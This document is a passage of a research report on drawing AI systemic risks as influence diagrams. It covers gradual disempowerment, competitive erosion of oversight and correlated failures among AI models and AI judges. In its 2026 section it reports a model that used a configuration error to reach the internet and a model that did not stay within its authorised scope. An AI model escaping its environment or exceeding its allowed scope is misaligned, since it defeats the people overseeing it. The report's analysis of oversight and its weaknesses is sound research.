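| Time slices | 50 nodes and 96 arrows for 24 periods, or two slices and a rule for repeating them | Yes | Yes |
| Causal loop diagram | Two nodes and two arrows with plus signs | No | No |
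| Stock-and-flow diagram | Two stocks, each with an outflow that depends on the other | Yes | By running it many times with different inputs |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Two concepts and two weighted arrows | Only with a suitable updating rule | No |

With **time slices**, economic and political influence at period 0 each have arrows to both variables at period 1, and so on. The result is still an influence diagram, so experts can attach probabilities to it and connect it to the nodes for misalignment and misuse. However, each added period makes the diagram larger. Even with only two slices, readers have to work out that "political influence, period 0" and "political influence, period 1" are the same variable at different times, and the diagram doesn't show the feedback as a loop.

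Researchers can code interviews against a diagram with time slices if they ignore the dates and count each variable once. If they counted the copy in each time slice separately, someone who mentioned both variables would have named two of 50 nodes and would score 4% for coverage, even though the diagram has no other variables.

The score has a second weakness in any notation, because it counts the nodes a respondent mentions but not the arrows between them. Suppose one respondent says, "Once people stop earning, politicians stop listening." Another says the same and adds, "Then they cut the benefits that people live on." Both mention economic and political influence, so they get the same score, though only the second describes the loop. To distinguish them, coders need to record arrows as well as nodes, and note separately whether a respondent describes the complete loop.

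A **causal loop diagram** shows the circle directly. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, so a fall in one leads to a fall in the other. A minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop reinforces a change if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and counteracts the change if the number is odd. Resistance would form a counteracting loop, because less influence leads to more resistance and more resistance leads to more influence.

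Coders would find causal loop diagrams the easiest of the four notations to use, since ordinary remarks about causes often include a direction. People can also describe such loops in words. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, names its loops. In the "Misinformation-Governance-Gap Loop", AI makes misinformation cheaper to spread, and the resulting deregulation benefits the people who spread it. But a causal loop diagram has no quantities, so it can't show whether resistance is stronger than the loop it opposes. In the two-variable example, that determines whether people keep their influence.

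In a **stock-and-flow diagram**, a stock is an amount that builds up or drains, like water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. Economic influence would be a stock with an outflow of 0.1 times the political shortfall. This notation represents accumulation, speed and feedback, and a computer can simulate the result. It suits published models already written as equations for rates of change. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), for example, models a loop in which people's thinking affects the quality of data, the data affect AI models, and the models affect people's thinking.

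The drawback is that experts must supply an equation and a number for every flow. For a loop that nobody has yet observed from start to finish, those numbers would be guesses, and a smooth curve on a screen could make them look like findings. Coding would also become harder. Coders would need separate categories for statements about stocks, such as "people have hardly any say left", and statements about flows, such as "people are losing their say faster every year", particularly if lay people tend to confuse amounts with rates.

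A **fuzzy cognitive map** gives each concept a value, often between 0 and 1, and each arrow a weight, usually between −1 and 1. A computer updates the values repeatedly until they settle. Lay people can draw such maps, so researchers could compare them with the experts' map arrow by arrow, without first translating an interview into a map.

The numbers need more caution, because they depend on how the map updates its values. If the map holds the two shortfalls, gives both arrows a weight of 0.1 and adds each effect to the old value, it reproduces the example exactly. But many such maps pass every sum through an S-shaped curve to keep the values between 0 and 1. With the standard logistic curve, the shortfall jumps from 0.10 to 0.53 in one step and then settles at about 0.68, wherever it started. Deleting the arrow from economic to political influence now lowers the final political shortfall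 only from 0.68 to 0.66, so the curve has almost removed the effect of the loop even though the experts' beliefs are the same.

Two time slices seem the best choice for an expert diagram that also has to cover misalignment and misuse, because they are the only option that follows the same rules as the rest of the diagram. A small causal loop diagram beside them would help interviewers and coders see how the causes reinforce one another. The two are easy to combine because each arrow in the loop corresponds to one arrow between the slices. A stock-and-flow model would be worth building to test how much the conclusions depend on the experts' guesses, but it would make a poor checklist for interviews.

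### Where does the branch end?

Gradual disempowerment may have no single moment when humans lose control, so ending this branch with an event node called "humans lose control" would label it as a sudden takeover.

Experts could instead choose a threshold. In the two-variable example, influence falls below one half after 17 periods and below one quarter after 22. But nothing about the process changes at either point, so the threshold would be a convention. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), an economic model of how AI help can weaken people's ability to adapt, contrasts thresholds that researchers impose afterwards with a collapse point that follows from the model itself.

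A small change to the example produces a collapse point of the second kind. Suppose people can win back a fixed 0.02 of each kind of influence per period once they start to try. The loop takes 0.1 times the shortfall, so the gain and the loss are equal when the shortfall is 0.20. People slowly recover their influence if the shortfall is below that level and keep losing it if the shortfall is above. If they start after seven periods, when the shortfall is 0.195, they eventually succeed. If they wait one more period, the shortfall is 0.214 and the same effort fails, though nobody living through that period would notice anything special about it.

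Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim to have found such a point for human skill. Their model follows human capability *H* and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD$$

The first term is learning, which needs practice (1 − *D*) and some existing skill to build on (*H* + *ε*). The second is forgetting, which gets faster as people delegate more. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI outperforms people and when others are delegating too. While AI is less capable than a fully skilled human, the system has two stable states. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. Someone near the second state would relearn extremely slowly, because they have so little skill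 left to build on.

In simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI's ability is below 80% of an expert's. It falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 85%, and to 0.16 at 90%. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 85%. Their main evidence is that the capability equation fits mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries, with internet use standing in for delegation. That shows at most that scores fell as internet use rose in the way the equation predicts, not that any country crossed a threshold and failed to recover. By their own measure, which compares AI and human scores on tests such as the bar exam, GPT-4 had already reached 86% in March 2023. Whether AI has passed the threshold in practice therefore depends on how well those tests capture what people do at work.

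Skill is also only part of influence. Skilled people could still lose their votes, or they could go on voting without understanding the issues. In a diagram of gradual disempowerment, human skill would be one level node with an arrow into people's ability to take decisions back.

People's ability to take decisions back may be the best place to end the causal part of the branch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) assesses gradual disempowerment by whether people can preserve or restore meaningful agency as they delegate more. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations check whether they could bring back human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. "Ability to take decisions back" can be a level node. Researchers could partly test it, for instance by asking a hospital or a ministry to work for a week without its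 AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux also define a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a few people who rule with AI's help, so the definition covers the concentration of power that critics consider more likely. It is less useful as the only endpoint, because most people could lose all practical influence well before one coalition controlled everything.

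Experts may disagree about whether an irreversible loss of influence would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours mentions futures in which benevolent AI systems run society and people are happy, or in which humanity willingly hands over to AI systems that it considers worthy descendants. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* calls disempowerment a problem but not really an existential threat by itself. An influence diagram can show this disagreement because it separates what happens from how good or bad it is. Experts could agree on the arrows leading to "ability to take decisions back", add a node for how well people live, and give the same future very different values in the outcome node.

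## How can competitive erosion of oversight be drawn when no single decision causes it?

The diagram of gradual disempowerment includes competition as a cause of AI's growing share of work. Competition can also weaken the safeguards on that AI, because those who keep them become less competitive than those who don't. This is competitive erosion of oversight, where oversight includes testing a model before release, monitoring it afterwards and having people review its important decisions.

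The erosion can happen in two ways. Developers may cut safeguards in response to rivals, as when a company sees a competitor release a model after two weeks of testing and shortens its own tests to match. Or customers and investors may favour the less careful developer, so that a growing share of the AI in use comes from that developer even though none has changed its policy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each have half the market. People review 90% of the important decisions made by one company's systems and 30% of those made by the other's, so the average is 60%. If the less careful company's share grows to 80%, the average falls to 42%. The companies' records would show no decision that weakened oversight, because neither company made one. A pledge by both companies never to lower their standards would not have prevented the fall.

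### A game between two developers

In the first mechanism, each decision is a reasonable response to what someone else is doing or may do. Consider a simple game in which two developers choose at the same time whether to keep a safeguard or cut it. The numbers are illustrative and show how good each result is for developer A, then for developer B.

| | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
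| **A keeps oversight** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts oversight** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by keeping. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. Cutting gains A 1 point either way, and the same holds for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both cut and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept their safeguards.

A penalty above 1 removes the incentive to cut oversight. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer that cuts alone gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by not cutting, and one that cuts alongside its rival gets 0.5 instead of 1. But if regulators catch only half of all cuts, the penalty must be above 2 to deter a developer that maximizes its expected payoff.

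A promise without a penalty changes nothing in this game, because a developer still gains 1 by breaking it. But suppose a developer that cuts its safeguard alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust it. Each developer would then rather keep its safeguard if the other does, and cut only if the other cuts. In this version, which game theorists call a stag hunt, a believable assurance from each side would be enough for both to keep their safeguards. So whether AI companies need a regulator or only a way to reassure each other may depend on payoffs that nobody has measured.

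### Drawing the game

An ordinary influence diagram has one decision-maker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended the notation to several. Each player has its own decision nodes and utility nodes, while the chance nodes belong to no player. Arrows into a decision still show what the player knows when choosing.

The game above needs a decision node and a payoff node for each developer. Each decision has an arrow to both payoffs. No arrow joins the two decisions, because neither developer sees the other's choice before making its own. The diagram therefore obeys the rule against loops, even though people would naturally describe the situation as a circle in which A cuts because B will and B cuts because A will.

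Koller and Milch put that circle in a second drawing, the relevance graph. It contains only the decisions, and an arrow from A's decision to B's means that A may need to know how B will choose in order to choose well. In a simultaneous game where both decisions affect both payoffs, the arrows run both ways. The arrows can form a loop because they show whose reasoning depends on whose, not the order of causes.

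The relevance graph shows only that A's best choice may depend on B's. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting is better for A whatever B does, while in the stag hunt A needs to know what B will do. Yet both games have the same influence diagram and relevance graph, because only the payoffs differ. Two experts who disagree about whether mutual promises would be enough could therefore approve the same drawing without noticing their disagreement, unless they compared the payoffs.

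Influence diagrams stay compact as more companies are added. If ten developers each choose between keeping and cutting, a game tree, which draws every sequence of choices as a separate path, has 1,024 endings, while the influence diagram has ten decisions and ten payoffs. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, add that these diagrams often show parts of a game's structure that trees obscure. They concede that trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better, where earlier events determine which choices remain. A company that goes bankrupt, for instance, has no later choices to draw.

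Experts could also add a chance node for a serious accident, with arrows into it from both developers' decisions and an arrow from it to a payoff node for the public. The diagram would then show that an accident can harm the public, which has no decision node.

Each developer's knowledge of the other also matters. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) describes a pattern called revealing-denying, in which one player can let information reach another or block it. Rivals can respond to a company's test results if it publishes them, but not if it quietly drops the test. An arrow from A's published results to B's decision would show the difference.

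### A single node for competitive pressure

The alternative is to draw one level node called "competitive pressure", with an arrow to "oversight". This takes little space, and a coder can easily match it to an interview remark such as "they're all racing each other". But it makes competition look like an outside force acting on the companies. A reader can't see that the companies might all prefer everyone to keep their safeguards, why a penalty would help, or that oversight can fall while every company's policy stays the same.

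Koller and Milch's method can keep more of the game in an ordinary diagram. Once experts specify how a developer will choose in each situation, its decision can be treated as a chance node. They might say that a developer has a 70% chance of cutting a safeguard if its rivals cut theirs last year and a 20% chance if they didn't. The diagram no longer shows the payoffs, but it still shows that one company influences another. The table shows a version built from level nodes.

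| Level node | What a high value means | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Customers and investors strongly reward speed | none |
| Cost of safeguards | Safeguards take a lot of time and money | none |
| Enforced rules | Cutting a safeguard costs a company more than it gains | none |
| Developers' oversight | Developers test and monitor thoroughly | the three nodes above, rivals' oversight last year |
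| Market share of less careful developers | Most AI in use comes from them | competitive pressure, developers' oversight |
| Oversight of AI in use | People check most of the important things AI systems do | developers' oversight, market share |

"Last year" refers to an earlier time slice. Time slices also handle the loops in gradual disempowerment. The arrow from competitive pressure to developers' oversight represents companies cutting safeguards, and the arrow from competitive pressure to market share represents customers and investors switching to other companies. "Oversight of AI in use" can then lead into both the misalignment and the misuse branches.

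### How safety engineers met the same problem

Engineers who investigated industrial disasters had to explain how safeguards wore away without anyone deciding to remove them. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on court reports about several disasters, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Zeebrugge ferry capsizing. He concluded that the organisations had drifted towards an accident under competitive pressure to cut costs, and that the disasters were not simply coincidences of independent mistakes.

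He pictured work as taking place inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the company goes broke, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from the economic boundary and workers push it away from the workload boundary, so everyday adjustments tend to move it towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes it back only while the campaign lasts.

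Backup safeguards can hide the drift, because breaching one of several layers of protection has no visible effect and so nobody corrects it. One person's room for error then depends on which other layers colleagues elsewhere have already weakened. Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge case traces the capsizing to choices about ship design, harbours, cargo, passenger numbers and schedules. People in separate departments made these choices, each trying to save money or time. He thought that if someone had prevented the act that set off such an accident, another act would very likely have set it off later.

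Rasmussen and Svedung developed a diagram called an AcciMap to show these influences. Their example is a truck that slid off a road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The bottom layers of the map contain the road, the weather, the driver's speed and the ruptured tank. The layers above contain company planning, local government, regulators and national policy. The map has boxes for competition and road budgets as well as for the boulder at the roadside.

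An AcciMap's layers would make a useful checklist for an AI diagram, since experts could ask at each layer who weakens or maintains oversight. But investigators make an AcciMap by working back from an accident that has happened. To use one for an AI catastrophe, experts would have to invent the accident first, and if they invented a dramatic one, they might go back to drawing event nodes.

Rasmussen also gives a reason to change the table above. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, he found that insurers and national administrations had been "neutralised by competition", so the bodies meant to restrain shipowners faced the same pressure as the owners. Countries also compete, so the AI diagram may need an arrow from competitive pressure to enforced rules.

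Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* proposed replacing the usual chain of events with a model based on systems theory. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes illustrate such a chain with the DC-10 airliner: a cargo door fails, the floor collapses, the hydraulics fail and the plane crashes. Psych Safety's summary of Leveson's work, also titled *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, lists two of her objections to these chains. First, investigators choose where to stop tracing the chain back, and they usually choose a convenient point. Second, a chain explains accidents caused by broken parts well but misses those in which every part worked as designed and the parts interacted badly.

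Both objections apply to competition between AI developers. An investigator could stop tracing causes at the engineer who skipped a test, the manager who set the deadline or the rival whose release prompted it, and each company might have been following its own policy. Leveson instead explains accidents by "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints" at each level of a system, as quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016). This is a reason to draw a level node for how well someone enforces a safeguard rather than an event node called "safeguard fails".

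### What happened in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped an earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by citing a collective action problem: if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

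In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if its precautions fall short of its competitors' and they can all make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. These conditions are unusually direct evidence for an arrow from rivals' oversight to a developer's commitments.

The policy is weaker evidence that competition has lowered safeguards in practice. It says that the situation it warns about "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and that earlier versions already let the company relax its standards if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The main change was to the starting point.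 Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards that it might weaken if rivals didn't match them, and it now promises less but may do more if rivals adopt strong safeguards too.

The change had other causes besides competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that stricter ones might be impossible without help from others. It also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Rasmussen thought the most promising way to limit drift was to make the boundary of safe operation visible, but Anthropic couldn't see that boundary clearly.

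Influence between rivals can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since, but worry that some will now use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

Later in the year, the leading companies slowed down in ways that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't predict. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) described the race as close to paused, although no formal agreement existed. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times,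 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause of 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI kept competing, and by late November it had released a successor, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

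Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the game. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for better safeguards and said that no incident had caused it. Smaller research projects continued, which recovered some of the lost time. Even so, Anthropic would not have waited if it always gained by cutting safeguards.

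Investors didn't obviously punish it. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, says Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. But a broker had recommended the shares that day and they had joined a major stock index, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors view caution.

### Why the companies want rules

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of these companies wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September, even if it meant somewhat less growth. Amodei has since asked Congress to give the government power to block the training or release of models, and argues that only a law can make every company comply.

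Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same request, since a penalty that binds everyone raises each company's score from 2 points to 3. Companies that wanted to burden smaller rivals would make it too, so we can't tell their motive from the request alone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb costs that start-ups can't. Knowing which companies the rules would cover would help us judge the motive, but Amodei has left that threshold to regulators.

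A private agreement to slow down could violate competition law. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Companies would also need to verify that others were complying. OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, but its chief scientist concedes that labs calculate it differently.

As of early December, nobody could observe how binding rules would change the labs' behaviour. The labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that no new laws or real enforcement had followed.

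### Which arrows to draw

Experts could use solid arrows for influences that have some evidence and dashed arrows for conjectures. Based on the evidence from 2026, the branch would look like this.

| Arrow | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' oversight to a developer's commitments | Solid | Anthropic's policy states the dependence, and other companies adopted similar policies |
| Cost of safeguards to a developer's commitments | Solid | Anthropic kept the affordable safeguards and made the costliest ones depend on others |
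| Visible incidents to developers' oversight | Solid | OpenAI stopped training and repaired its defences after a model reached the internet |
| Competitive pressure to weaker safeguards in practice | Dashed | Employees report the pressure, but Anthropic kept its protections and both companies paused some training |
| Competitive pressure to market share of less careful developers | Dashed | One day's share price is no test |
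| Enforced rules to developers' oversight | Dashed | The game predicts it, but no binding rules were there to test |

The evidence supports adding two nodes to the earlier version of the branch. The first is "visible incidents", which can lead to oversight being restored, though Rasmussen's work suggests this would not happen for erosion that backup safeguards conceal. The second is "commitments", which needs to be separate from "developers' oversight" because a company can weaken a promise without changing what it does, or leave the promise unchanged and quietly do less.

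The dashed lines also affect how researchers score interviews. If a respondent says that AI companies will drop their safeguards to win, coders should record a match with a disputed arrow. Many people inside those companies take this belief seriously, but the events of 2026 don't establish it, so coders shouldn't score a respondent who doubts it as less accurate.

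## How can correlated failures be drawn?

A correlated failure happens when many systems fail together more often than they would by chance. If ten hospitals use ten unrelated AI systems to check prescriptions, a dangerous error at one gives no reason to expect errors at the other nine. If all ten use the same system, they may make the same error in the same week. This can happen even if nobody misuses the system, the system has no aims of its own, and every hospital has kept its safeguards.

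### Three sources of correlation

| Source | Example | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Ten hospitals rent the same model, and an update introduces a fault | One node for the fault, with an arrow to each hospital |
| Similar training | Ten hospitals use different models that learned the same mistake from similar data | One node for the shared blind spot, with an arrow to each model |
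| Contagion | One hospital's failure sends its patients to the next, which can't cope | Arrows from one hospital to another |

A shared component and similar training both need a common parent, which is a single node with arrows into all the systems it affects. Contagion needs arrows between the systems. If hospital A can overwhelm B and B can overwhelm A, those arrows form a loop, so the diagram needs time slices, as it did for gradual disempowerment.

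The sources of correlated failure also have different remedies. Keeping a second supplier can protect a hospital against a faulty component, but not if both suppliers' models have the same blind spot. It also can't stop patients arriving from a nearby hospital.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, distinguishes single points of failure, correlated failures with a shared outside trigger, and failures that arise when agents interact. It puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, so a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. It also reports that most application developers keep backups with other providers, which should limit the damage.

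### Ten institutions

If, for illustration, ten institutions each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

Now suppose the institutions share a component that develops a fault in 4% of years. In a year with the fault, each institution fails with probability 0.9. In other years, each fails with probability 0.0146, which keeps its overall chance of failure at 5%. The chance that all ten fail is now

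$$0.04\times 0.9^{10}+0.96\times 0.0146^{10}\approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4%, nearly all of it from years with the shared fault.

| In a given year | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| A particular institution fails | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No institution fails | 60% | 83% |
| At least five fail | 0.006% | 4% |
| All ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1.4% |

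An institution can't detect the difference from its own records, because it fails about once in 20 years either way. The shared component even makes the group look safer in most years, because years without any failure become more common.

A diagram of one typical institution therefore doesn't show the risk. Its "institution fails" node would have the same 5% chance in both cases. Adding "fault in the AI system" as a cause wouldn't help, because the diagram still wouldn't show that the same fault affects the other nine institutions. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses UK financial regulation, likewise describes how firms that build on the same few models acquire a dependency that none of them can see from its own position or fix with its own controls.

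The mental models approach is prone to this mistake because it builds diagrams around one audience's choices. A householder's radon diagram can leave out the neighbours without losing anything, but a hospital's diagram of AI failure could miss the most serious outcome if it leaves out other hospitals.

Experts can draw one institution instead of all ten, put a box around it marked "× 10", and leave the shared fault outside the box. Statisticians call this box a plate. An arrow from the box can then lead to a level node for the number of institutions that fail at the same time, which is where the two columns of the table differ.

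The diagram also needs a level node for how many institutions rely on the same component. The fault may appear overnight, but that reliance could have grown for years, and a diagram showing only the fault would make the failure look like a sudden accident.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what happens when everyone uses the same algorithm. They called this "monoculture", after the farming term, because one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can use either its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm that both can access. Under some conditions, each firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. When the firms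 share a ranking, the one that chooses second has to take the algorithm's next choice and loses the benefit of an independent evaluation. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it gives experts a reason to draw an arrow from competition to reliance on shared models.

Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether decision-makers that share training data or models produce more similar outcomes, with the same people getting bad results from all of them. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the models were adapted.

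More recent studies compare separately built language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other set, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the study controlled for models having the same developer.

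The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to research on creative writing in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* That research compared models' answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues corrected for this.

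*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied AI judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, on 400 pairs of answers. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For comparison, failures in the ten-institution example have a correlation of about 0.63.

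A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average error correlation. The three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges out of five smaller models by prompting each model in two ways. Those ten had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using different companies' models made little difference among the strongest judges: errors had a correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

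Correlated failures matter for the oversight branch because people increasingly use AI models to check other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A shared blind spot therefore needs arrows to both "oversight of AI in use" and the systems being overseen.

### How often does every model fail?

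Correlations between pairs of systems don't determine how often all of them fail together. Three systems could each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But the failure rates and pairwise correlations can be the same when either one or all three systems fail each time, and then all three fail together one time in four. They can also be the same when either none or two fail each time, so all three never fail together.

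Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. Of 330 mathematics problems, 17 (5.2%) were answered wrongly by all 67 models, which came from 21 providers. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. Chen explains the gap with a formula like the one for the ten institutions, in which all the models fail on some problems and their remaining errors are independent.

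Whether every model fails on the same question depends heavily on the kind of test. At least one of 52 models answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. When dozens of models choose from listed options, one may guess correctly by chance.

These counts are small, and the marking could be a common cause, since a wrong answer key would count against every model. Failing a hard problem is also unlike an institution's collapse. The study is still good evidence that experts should directly estimate how often most systems would fail together, rather than infer it from how similar any two systems are.

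Some designs for AI systems assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes this about repeated runs of a model, so two runs with a 5% error rate each would both be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between errors in repeated answers from one model.

### What should the common parent be called?

A researcher can find shared errors without knowing what caused them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) distinguishes shared difficulty, where many models fail on the same question, from a shared attractor, a wrong answer that many models choose. Legal questions provide a clear example of an attractor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For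 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the statistical pattern that a common parent produces. For any one question, a model's repeated estimates had practically independent errors. But across questions, different models' average errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The common parent could be similar training or something about the questions, and the study doesn't identify which.

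Other evidence on causes is inconclusive. Hossain and colleagues tested whether training on people's preferences makes models' errors more correlated. They gave three small models extra training of this kind, and the models' errors became slightly less correlated. But the experiment was brief, so the much longer training that leading models receive could still be a cause.

"Shared blind spot" is therefore a safer name for the common parent than "similar training". Experts could draw solid arrows from the blind spot to each model's errors and a dashed arrow, which marks a conjecture, from similar training to the blind spot.

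### How strong is the evidence for contagion?

There is less direct evidence that failures spread from one AI system to another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models contagion in finance, but it uses illustrative numbers and calls estimating the strength of contagion from real records an unsolved problem. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, the UK's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible risk to the whole system. That warning concerns a shared component and doesn't show that failures would pass between firms.

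Errors could also spread from AI systems to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 forecasting questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. Human forecasts moved towards those of AI models, but both were moving towards the truth. After accounting for this, Spiro found no clear AI influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that none existed.

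Spiro also reports a correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors. This figure needs caution, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing in common except not knowing the answers.

For now, arrows from one AI system's failure to another's should be dashed.

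### When is a shared system still better?

A shared system may be more reliable than the separate ones it replaces. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less of a problem than critics think. In hiring, for example, a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed if the number of jobs stays the same. This argument doesn't apply to institutional failures, because the number of hospitals that can fail in one week isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan think the better case for diversity is that several algorithms can combine different information.

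The accuracy of individual models can matter more than their diversity. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms did best with the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection. Hossain and colleagues found mixed results for majority votes. On one dataset, the three leading judges were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more diverse group of 11. On another, the diverse group was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

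Shared behaviour can also help in normal conditions and do great harm in unusual ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI traders replace traders who buy and sell at random. With sound information, the AI traders kept prices closer to the asset's true value. But when they all read commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued, mispricing rose to five to seven times the baseline. Even if AI traders removed all mispricing in normal times, they would increase average mispricing if such commentary prevailed more than 14–20% of the time. The AI traders' decisions in this market had both shared information and a shared model as common parents.

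The ten institutions illustrate the trade-off between reliability and correlation. Suppose a better shared system cuts each institution's yearly chance of failure from 5% to 2%. The system develops a fault in 1% of years, and in those years each institution fails with probability 0.9. The average number of failures falls from 0.5 to 0.2 a year, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year rises from almost zero to 0.35%.

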